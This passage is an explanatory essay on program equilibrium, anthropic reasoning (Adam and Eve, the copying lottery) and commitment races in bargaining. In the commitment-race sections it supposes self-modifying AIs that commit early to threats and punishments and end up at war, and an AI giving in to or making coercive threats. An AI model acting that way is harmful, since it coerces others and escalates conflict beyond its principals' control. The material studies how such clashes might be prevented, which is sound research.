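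This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. The proof applies only to agents that can represent their own reasoning and the resources it uses, and few organizations reason like that. Barasz and colleagues say that applying their results to governments and companies would not be straightforward. The argument doesn't depend on complete certainty, though. Critch and colleagues describe programs that each look for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q and, if they find one, cooperate with probability q. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

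### Simulation that sometimes stops

The other way out of the regress is to keep the simulation but make sure it ends. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the answer.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its answer. The last run in the chain therefore cooperates, and so does every run before it, so both programs always cooperate.

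The chance of exactly n simulations before the chain stops is (1 − ε)ⁿ × ε, and the average number is

(1 − ε)/ε

This is close to 1/ε when ε is small. If ε is 0.01, a program starts a chain of 99 simulations on average.

A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose you submit a program that cooperates with probability q when it meets Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies yours, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Its cooperation is worth 3 to you, and your own defection is worth 1, so you can expect

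3 × [ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so you do best by always cooperating. If ε is above 2/3, you do best by always defecting. At 2/3, you get 3 whatever you do, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. At ε = 1/2, a chain contains only one simulation on average, and a program that always defects gets 2.5 instead of 3.

You can't get round this by writing a program that cooperates only when it is simulated. The simulated copy receives the same input as the real one, so the program can't distinguish the two cases.

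Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulation corresponds to the later ones. The players get the benefits of a repeated game even though they play only once. Filan objected that it seems wasteful for two programs to keep calling each other when the answer is obvious. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the computation.

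The program's main advantage is that it only has to run its opponent, not analyze it. It also cooperates with programs that use proofs, such as FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it will cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate. Oesterheld shows that the policy in the third row of the table also cooperates with these programs. Players who choose different methods from this group can therefore still cooperate, whereas the exact-match program defects against all of them.

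### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to watch, and Oesterheld's method can fail to halt. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Let h be the probability that it ever finishes. It finishes if it stops at once, or if both of its simulations finish:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the programs ever give an answer is at most the smaller solution. If ε is 0.1, that probability is at most 1/9.

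In some games, each program only needs to simulate one other player, chosen at random. But this isn't enough for a player that has to punish whoever defected first, because a simulated player that defects may be cheating or may be punishing somebody else.

Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by having each program set the depth of its simulations at the start. The program counts how many numbers in a random list come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, but gives them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. If they work in the same way, their counts are lower than its own, so the process has to end. The program then responds to the results, as a player in a repeated game responds to earlier rounds.

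How much this achieves depends on whether the programs share the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, the programs can support in equilibrium any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. This folk theorem is almost as broad as Tennenholtz's. If each program has its own random numbers, some of these equilibria no longer exist.

In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can defect and take 14 unless both of the others punish him by hiring lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

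Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, using a random number so far down the list that it stays the same throughout another program's simulations. In each of the other programs' simulations, the first pirate then defects either every time, with probability three-quarters, or never. Without shared random numbers, the two programs' results are independent, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, more than by cooperating. The others could punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, but the first pirate would still get about 10.66.

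Cooper and colleagues prove that if programs work only by running one another, have no shared random numbers, and never punish by failing to halt, they cannot keep all three pirates cooperating. Exact-match programs can, since Tennenholtz's theorem covers this case. Simulation programs, which tolerate differences in wording, therefore support fewer deals than exact-match programs. Simulation still supports the usual range of deals in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma above.

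### Programs that always cooperate

FairBot and Oesterheld's program both cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They get 3 when they could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because many things in the world resemble CooperateBot but aren't agents. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. One could describe this as cooperation, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

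Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second requirement, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the requirement because it never finds a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and so defects. PrudentBot can prove this only by assuming that FairBot's axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger set to check the second requirement. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no program can exploit it.

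The extra test against DefectBot is essential. Suppose a program of this type bases its choice only on how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot also provably cooperates with the program, just as CooperateBot does, so the program can't distinguish the two and must treat them the same way.

PrudentBot's second requirement also excludes Oesterheld's program, because that program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement, so that the other program only has to defect against DefectBot with at least a threshold probability. If the threshold is no higher than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate.

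Whether it is wise to exploit CooperateBot depends on who might have sent it. Oesterheld described to Filan a player who chooses at random from a series of programs. The first, CooperateBot, always cooperates. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Defecting against CooperateBot raises your payoff by 1 if the player sent it, but loses you the second program's cooperation if the player sent that instead. So it makes sense to defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, but not necessarily against a program whose author has read this literature and might have sent a different one.

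No program does best against every opponent, because whatever program you submit, somebody could write one that cooperates with every program except yours. PrudentBot does well against opponents that ignore it or respond to its behaviour, and Barasz and colleagues think these are the ones it is likely to meet. They looked for a precise sense in which it is the best choice but did not find one.

### Policies with no consistent answer

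When both players adopt "I will if you will", there are two consistent outcomes, and Löb's theorem explains how a program can arrive at the better one. Other pairs of policies have no consistent outcome. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The Matcher wins 1 from the Mismatcher if the choices are the same and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the Matcher's policy is to play whatever the Mismatcher plays, and the Mismatcher's policy is to play the opposite of whatever the Matcher plays. If the Matcher plays heads, the Mismatcher plays tails, but then the Matcher's policy requires tails. Starting with tails leads to the same contradiction.

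Each policy makes sense on its own, since either player could follow theirs if the other simply chose a side. The contradiction comes only from combining them, so neither player can rule it out by examining their own commitment. By contrast, the hitchhiker's policy of paying if and only if the driver expects no payment by itself makes accurate prediction impossible.

The two policies have a consistent solution if they specify probabilities. Suppose the Matcher plays heads with probability p and the Mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The Matcher's policy is to play heads as often as the Mismatcher does, so p = q. The Mismatcher's policy is to play heads as often as the Matcher plays tails, so q = 1 − p. Both probabilities are therefore 1/2, and the Matcher wins only half the time, although its original policy was to match every time.

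Programs that simulate each other reach almost the same result. Suppose each program plays heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the other program. The Matcher then copies the simulated choice, and the Mismatcher reverses it. If p and q are the probabilities that the Matcher and the Mismatcher play heads, then p = 0.1 + 0.9q and q = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.55 and q ≈ 0.50. The Matcher wins about half the games, because the choice it copies is simulated and may differ from the Mismatcher's real one.

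Programs that search for proofs also give definite answers, but not the ones their authors wanted. Suppose the Matcher plays heads if it can prove that the Mismatcher will play heads, and otherwise plays tails. The Mismatcher plays tails if it can prove that the Matcher will play heads, and otherwise plays heads. If the Matcher found a proof, it would play heads. This would be provable, so the Mismatcher would play tails, and the Matcher would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, the Matcher therefore finds no proof and plays tails. The Mismatcher then can't prove that the Matcher plays heads, so it plays heads and wins. It wins only because of what each program does when its search fails. The Matcher would have won if it had been written to play tails on proving that the Mismatcher will play tails, and heads otherwise.

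Tennenholtz's theorem confirms that conditional commitments don't help either player here. Each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by tossing a coin, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. So the only payoffs that give both players at least their minimax value are 0 and 0, which they could get without reading each other's programs.

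## Committing to make copies of oneself

Conditional commitments influence other players because those players can read them. Under some theories, a commitment can also change how likely a person should think it is that a particular card is on top of a shuffled deck, even though the deck cannot read the commitment. The person commits to creating a large number of people, or copies of themselves, if a particular outcome occurs.

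### Reasoning as a random observer

The principle behind most of these cases is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom (2001) sets out in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Under the SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of your "reference class", which here means every intelligent observer who will ever have existed. This doesn't require a literal draw, since according to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), it can mean just that, before you know what your memories contain, you know they must be one of the sets of memories the universe produces.

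Bostrom supports the assumption with a thought experiment about a dungeon of 100 cells, 90 of them blue on the outside and 10 red, with a prisoner in each. A prisoner who can't see the outside should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, and if all the prisoners bet that their cell is blue, 90 of them will win.

In a second dungeon, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a coin. After tails it stops, and after heads it creates 99 more people in cells 2 to 100. You wake up, step outside and find that you are in cell 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed heads, so you should now give tails a probability of 100/101. Learning that you came early is evidence that few people come after you:

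odds of A against B = ordinary odds × (total observers if B) / (total observers if A)

The same reasoning produces the Doomsday argument. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that there will be 200 billion humans in total, and a 95 per cent chance of 200 trillion. Once you account for being roughly the 60 billionth human, the chance of the smaller total rises to 98 per cent. In Bostrom's next cases, unlike this one, people can control how many humans there will be.

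### Adam and Eve, UN++ and Quantum Joe

Adam and Eve are the only two people so far. They know that if Eve has a child, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, arguing that they are extremely unlikely to be the first two of billions of people. Adam and Eve haven't committed to anything, since the descendants would follow automatically from Eve having a child.

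In the second case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way to produce a child, and one morning they form a firm intention to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, there will be billions of people, and the chance of being among the first two will have been about one in a billion. The odds in favour of a deer are therefore about

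(1/10,000) / (1/1,000,000,000) = 100,000 to 1

so Adam can put his feet up and wait. He can even plan to do this on ten mornings in a row, though he would have to intend to create about 10⁴⁰ descendants.

In the third case, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and later that morning Eve decides that the queen of spades should be on top. They resolve to have a child unless it is. This time the event they seem to control has already happened.

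Bostrom's next example is set in the year 2100, when a world government called UN++ always carries out its decisions. Astronomers expect a series of damaging gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. The government resolves to build enough space colonies after each burst to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by a large factor.

Quantum Joe, who is alone in the universe, commits to making copies of himself by setting up a machine rather than by resolving to do it. He connects a quantum device, which outputs a random digit, to a cloning machine. A zero destroys the cloning machine, and any other digit makes it produce 10,000 clones of Joe.

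| Wanted outcome | Ordinary chance | Chance under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| No pregnancy | 50% | Over 99.9999% |
| A wounded deer | 0.01% | 99.999% |
| Queen of spades on top | 1.9% | Over 99.9999% |
| No gamma-ray burst, if one would multiply the population by 1,000 | 10% | 99.1% |
| A zero | 10% | 99.9% |

These plans resemble deterrent threats. The planner commits to creating the extra people after the outcome they don't want, so if the plan works, nobody has to carry it out.

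### The copying lottery

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky has the copies made when the planner gets the outcome they do want. Suppose you are a computer program, and you buy a lottery ticket with odds of a billion to one against you. You pause yourself just before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them back into one. If you lose, you just wake up.

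The lottery uses a quantum event, and Yudkowsky assumes that every result of such an event happens in some branch of reality. The winning branches have a weight of one in a billion, but each contains a trillion copies:

(1/1,000,000,000) × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000

The losing branches have a combined weight of almost 1, and each contains one of you. The odds that you will wake up a winner therefore seem to be about 1,000 to 1.

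The trick depends on all the branches being real. If only one result happens, Adam's reasoning counts against a win, because winning would make you an early member of a larger population.

The merging creates a further puzzle. Five seconds after waking, you should apparently be 99.9 per cent sure of having won. Anyone who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen, so you should be at least as sure then. But the copies have merged by fifteen seconds, and counting the people who remain gives a one in a billion chance that you won. When Yudkowsky put the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to find at five seconds that you have won, and at fifteen that you have lost. That requires giving up the ordinary rule for combining probabilities over time.

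Yudkowsky considers the view that identical copies add no experience. This may not rule out the trick, because each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget it before the merge. The trick doesn't work with quantum branches, because splitting and merging them leaves their total weight unchanged, but Yudkowsky sees no obvious way to apply a similar rule to computers.

### Why the plan must be firm

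On a morning without a deer, Adam and Eve would lose their home and get no meat by having a child. Likewise, once you have won the lottery, making the copies uses computing power and does nothing to help you win. As in the toxin puzzle, each plan requires an intention that the agent will have no reason to act on when the time comes. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by programming the computer beforehand and pausing the person who might reconsider, and Joe avoids it by connecting his machines.

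Adam has only his resolve to hold him to his plan, and even a small chance that he would back out ruins it. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent. The world could then contain just two people because a deer came (a chance of 0.01 per cent) or because no deer came and he backed out (about 1 per cent). The chance of a deer is therefore only about 1 per cent, however many descendants he intends to have.

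SSA also undermines his confidence that he will carry out the plan. If no deer comes, he either backs out and remains one of two people, or goes ahead and is among the first two of billions. Even if he starts out 99 per cent sure of going ahead, SSA makes the odds in that case about ten million to one in favour of his backing out. He can rely on the plan only if he is almost perfectly certain that he will carry it out, and it is hard to see how he could be. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* about UN++, which would have to be certain to stick to its plan.

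Unreliable follow-through matters much less in the lottery case because the copies are made when the person gets the outcome they want. Even if only one winner in ten makes the copies, the odds of waking up a winner are still about 100 to 1 in favor.

### Whether Adam can summon a deer

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has magic powers, even though he seems to have them. An outside observer who knew every objective fact Adam knows would still put the chance of a deer coming at one in ten thousand. If Adam tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would come. To work out what would have happened if Adam had formed the intention, Bostrom considers the possible world most like ours in which he does. That world has the same laws of nature, and its deer start the morning in the same places. For Adam, forming the intention is evidence that a deer will come, as a falling barometer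 is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come.

Adam can follow this argument without accepting its conclusion. We know the plan would fail partly because we know that many people came after Adam, and he doesn't know that. Bostrom adds that any probabilistic rule misleads some of its users, such as the ten prisoners in red cells, and that the first two humans are in a very unusual position.

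This answers the charge that SSA implies telekinesis, but under SSA Adam should still wait for a deer that almost certainly won't come, advice that Bostrom calls "deeply counterintuitive". Joe's case is just as odd, because someone who knows that an event has a 10 per cent objective chance should normally be 10 per cent confident of it. Bostrom answers that this rule applies only to people without certain kinds of extra information, and that Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers is such information.

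Whether UN++ should adopt its plan depends on the decision theory it uses. An evidential theorist adopts it if the bursts would be bad enough, because adopting it is evidence that they won't happen. A causal theorist normally rejects it, because space colonies don't affect distant stars. But Bostrom notes that if a long enough run of coincidences would itself count as causation, a causal theorist's choice depends on what they expect to choose, because they have reason to think the plan works if they expect to adopt it and that it doesn't if they expect to reject it.

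### Changing the sample

Bostrom later moved beyond SSA. *Observation Selection Theory* replaces whole observers with "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets different moments have different reference classes. When Adam knows that he is one of the first two people, he is in a very different state from his descendants, so he may leave their moments out of his reference class. If he does, their number is not evidence about the deer, and the deer's chance stays at one in ten thousand.

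The reference class can't be too narrow. Suppose that on one theory two of the world's three inhabitants have black beards, and on a rival theory only one does. If you have a black beard, that should favour the first theory by two to one. But if your reference class contains only people who see what you see, your observation is certain on both theories, so having a black beard favours neither. Bostrom therefore requires a wider class but doesn't say exactly how wide, and he grants that people who can accept the strange conclusions may keep the universal class. Being free to choose a class lets Adam avoid the absurd prediction but doesn't explain why it was wrong.

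The main rival to SSA is the self-indication assumption (SIA). In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong defines it as reasoning as if you were a random member of all the observers who might exist, not just those who do. SIA favours worlds with more observers, which exactly cancels the effect in Adam's case. A world with a billion times as many people is a billion times more likely to include you, but you are a billion times less likely to be one of its first two, so the deer's chance is again one in ten thousand.

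Bostrom illustrates a drawback of SIA with a case he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since the larger number is already a trillion trillion times more likely.

SIA doesn't fully remove the lottery puzzle either. Before the draw, there is one of you whether you win or lose, so SIA gives you no reason to expect a win. But during the ten seconds, if you have woken up and haven't yet looked at the screen, you should be almost sure under SIA that you won.

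### Choosing a policy without these probabilities

In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent uses neither assumption and chooses the policy that is best given the ordinary probabilities. The main example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday. If a coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The probability of tails when she wakes is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA.

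Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit her later selves on Sunday, as long as they remember the commitment and share her preferences. If she wants the most money in total, a policy of paying £x is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

because after tails she buys twice. She should therefore pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per waking self, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay only up to 1/2. Her choices match one assumption or the other, but the difference comes from what she values.

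Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings" to cover agents who can't commit one another. These are beliefs about how two agents' choices relate that come true if both agents hold them. For example, two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so. An agent that follows the theory accepts such a belief about itself and any agent that would also accept it, then picks the best policy. A causal theorist can object that one agent's choice still doesn't affect the other's.

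The theory makes the presumptuous philosopher less strange. A philosopher who cares about everyone will bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because a trillion trillion philosophers would each win the bet, while one who cares only about himself will bet at even odds.

Armstrong leaves Adam and Eve and UN++ for later work, but his method extends to them easily. Adam shouldn't make his plan, because it gives him only the one in ten thousand chance of a deer that he had anyway, and if no deer comes, he loses Eden. UN++ might have a reason to build its colonies if it cares about average wellbeing, since the harm from a burst would lower the average less with a thousand times as many people. But that reason would still hold after the burst, so the government wouldn't need to commit in advance. The plan also wouldn't make a burst any less likely.

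In the lottery, similarly, a trillion copies enjoying a win for ten seconds have over 300,000 years of pleasure between them. Multiplied by the chance of winning, that is still nearly three hours per ticket. Someone who values every copy's pleasure may therefore think the copying worthwhile, and still have a reason to do it after winning. Someone who cares only about the person left after the merge gains nothing. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tests this by asking whether to give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the copies gets two after a win. In a million-to-one lottery with a trillion copies, the trade gives up one bar for an expected return of two bars divided by a million trillion, so its author doesn't expect to win through the trick.

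This settles what to do only for people who know how much they care about their copies. Wei Dai, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, imagined someone who will be tortured in an hour and could first make many copies of themselves who won't be. If that person mainly wants to avoid experiencing the torture, it matters whether making copies makes them less likely to experience it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no assignment of probabilities to such questions is rationally compelling. Dai spent years looking for one before concluding that these probabilities should play no role in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves.

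## Commitments that clash or are made too early

When Adam plans to summon a deer, nobody else is making a rival plan. In a game of Chicken, somebody is. Kahn's driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but so can the other driver. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with yours listed first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
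| You go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver learns in time that you have committed to going straight, they swerve and lose 1 rather than crash and lose 10, and you gain 1. If you learn of their commitment first, you swerve. If you both commit before learning what the other has done, you crash and each lose 10.

Neither driver has to be reckless for this to happen. Suppose you think there is a probability q that the other driver has already committed. If they haven't, they will see your commitment and swerve, so committing is worth (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. If you wait, you will swerve if they have committed. Assuming you both swerve if they haven't, waiting is worth −q. Committing is better whenever q is below 1/10, so two drivers who each put q at 5 per cent will both commit and crash.

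### The race to commit first

A commitment race is a contest in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them "consequentialists". If someone has put them in a bad position on purpose, they simply make the best of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

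1. Consequentialists give in to credible threats, unless giving in would hurt their reputation too much.
2. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating.
3. So an agent can largely control the others if they learn of its commitments before they make their own.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned or thought as much as it otherwise would.
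5. Agents that commit in ignorance may choose foolishly, and two agents that don't know of each other's commitments may make incompatible ones.
6. If they can't back out, the result can be disastrous for both.

A commitment is "early" or "first" here if the other player learns of it before choosing, even if it hasn't been made yet. Suppose Alice studies Bob on Monday and works out that on Friday he will commit to going straight, whatever she does. She will swerve, so Bob gets the better outcome even though he commits four days later. Understanding an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives each side a reason to stop thinking and commit.

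One reader objected that a driver can defeat the other driver's commitment by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself like a commitment, because the driver fixes how they will act and hopes the other driver notices. The drivers can still crash if both wear blindfolds.

Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks this is partly because people can't bind themselves very firmly. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI that can rewrite its own code might not have this protection. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

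### When both sides think they are being fair

Commitments can clash even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other defines it by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

Kokotajlo gave no figures, but a dispute over 90 acres of land shows how this could happen. Alice can use all of the land. Bob can use 45 acres, and any more would be worthless to him. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

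The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two people's gains, so each gets 45 acres, since 45 × 45 = 2,025 is the largest possible product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get. Alice could get at most 90 acres and Bob at most 45, so she gets 60 and he gets 30, two-thirds of the maximum for each.

| Standard of fairness | Alice's share | Bob's share |
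|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 |

Both standards are reasonable. They differ because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes account of Alice's ability to use more land than Bob, while the Nash solution here does not. Suppose each has vowed to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share, and that Alice uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and Bob the Nash standard. She claims 60 acres and he claims 45, which is 15 more than there are. Alice thinks Bob deserves only 30 acres and Bob thinks Alice deserves only 45, so they fight, although both would have preferred either division to fighting. If they had held each other's standards, they would have claimed only 75 acres in total.

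### Whether clever agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when an opponent seems committed. Suppose you and someone else have $10 to divide, and you think $5 each is fair. The other person demands $6, and if you refuse, you both get nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. If the demand were $9, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. In both cases the other person can expect slightly less than $5, so they gain nothing by demanding more than $5, however early they commit to it.

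This is much gentler than vowing to fight. If Bob treated Alice's claim to 60 acres in this way, he would agree nearly three-quarters of the time, and she would get just under 45 acres on average. But he would average only about 22 acres, compared with the 30 he could get by giving in. More than a quarter of the time, an honest disagreement about fairness would leave them both with nothing.

The policy also assumes that the other side will adapt to it. A critic pointed out that an opponent could apply the same kind of policy to your idea of a fair share, punishing you according to how far it is from theirs, which would give you a reason to change it. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't play that way, but the critic saw no reason to expect most of them to agree on this. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that it has a good solution even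 in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like.

If enough agents refuse to reward threats, though, making threats is no longer worthwhile. In the game of Chicken above, committing to go straight stops being worthwhile once more than one in ten of the other drivers would go straight regardless. Kokotajlo accepts that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He worries that people will build AIs that wouldn't, because under textbook theories of rationality, agents should make the best response to whatever the other side does.

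Updateless agents can act at any time as if they had committed long ago. One reader argued that they can therefore work out the right commitment once they are in the situation, using all the intelligence they have by then, rather than racing to commit early. Kokotajlo replied that it is unclear what this means. An agent's present intelligence includes what it has learned about its opponents, and it is hard to say what to remove when the agent imagines having thought about the situation beforehand. Kokotajlo also compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to race to become updateless too. Since updateless agents rely on their priors, two of them can crash because each began by thinking that the other would probably swerve.

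DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that agents that follow the same decision theory may still make incompatible demands, because they may model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

An essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI would be under no time pressure. It could think for as long as it liked, provided it committed before it looked at what the other side had done. It could also choose a commitment that makes small clashes cheap. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51 per cent. Each also commits to destroying anything above 49 per cent that the other takes, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If each ends up with x per cent, then

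x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x), so x = 47

The two sides lose 6 per cent of the pie between them. The second penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, someone could demand 70 per cent at no risk, since at worst they would get the 49 per cent they could have had by asking for less. But the losses grow quickly. If each side demanded 60 per cent under the same kind of rule, each would get only 20 per cent.

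The author lost confidence in the argument within days. One problem was that each side might accidentally imagine the other accurately while deciding what to commit to. A more serious one was that a careful agent could add an exception, giving in to anyone who had become completely stubborn without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless because the exception can't encourage agents who don't know about it, but if careful agents add it, those who become stubborn in ignorance win, and the race starts again. The author still thinks the rule might stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

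### Why conditional commitments can clash too

One remedy is to make commitments conditional, for example "I will demand 60 per cent unless you have already done so". Programs that read each other's source code can carry out such commitments exactly, but each side still has a reason to commit first.

Suppose Bob decides to read Alice's program before he chooses his own, so that he can avoid a clash. DiGiovanni points out that Alice can anticipate this and write her program to demand more from anyone who has looked. If it demands 70 per cent of the pie when Bob looks and 50 when he doesn't, Bob gets 30 by looking and giving way. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets it unless Alice has demanded more than he expected, in which case they fight and he gets nothing. Not looking is better for him as long as the chance of a fight is below 40 per cent. Bob could instead submit a program that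 lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's, but she could write hers to demand more from such programs.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for two people. Slot 1 gives the first person a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

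One sensible program demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that unconditionally demands the other slot. If you expect your opponent to submit this conditional program, your best reply is the unconditional demand, which gets you 3. If both people reason like this, both submit unconditional demands and no meeting takes place. Each person made the best choice given a mistaken belief about what the other would submit.

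An agent can also commit in stages. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents can make partial commitments early, such as handing the negotiation to a successor that follows certain norms of impartiality, and settle the details after they have learned more. An agent that isn't ready to commit can refuse to receive news of the other side's commitments, so that nobody gains by rushing to influence it. Refusing is risky because the other side might also refuse.

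### Making a clash less costly

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether people who send representatives to play a game for them could change the representatives' instructions so that nobody would do worse than by default, however the representatives played. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair or to make smaller demands.

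DiGiovanni and colleagues construct these improvements with programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which makes its owner's usual demands, and a proposal for what to do if the defaults clash. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of the improvement.
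4. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

In the scheduling game, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults choose different slots. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, and neither gives up the chance of getting 3. Alice can't exploit this as she could exploit a program that simply lowers its demands. If her program demands more because Bob's renegotiates, his program doesn't accept the switch to slot 3.

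DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about their beliefs, people will always be willing to use some program of this kind. They also prove that people will be willing to renegotiate at least until each gets the payoff of their worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each person is sure of a payoff of at least 1. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the guarantee as no less than a player's least preferred trade. This guarantee is valuable when fighting is worse than surrender. It helps Bob much less in the land dispute, because giving Alice all 90 acres is also efficient.

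The main assumption is that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, an April 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AIs, lists this among several assumptions that need more study. Others are that both sides commit independently and that each can verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. DiGiovanni also says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

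The agenda gives two main examples of safe Pareto improvements. In the first, a form of renegotiation, two sides agree to bargain as usual but, if they fail, to simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. In the second, an agent adopts a "surrogate goal". For example, a company that expects rivals to threaten its factory could give its AI negotiator a new desire to protect a worthless trophy, slightly stronger than its desire to protect the factory. Rivals would then do better to threaten the trophy. The negotiator would give in as often as before, but when it refused, the company would lose only the trophy.

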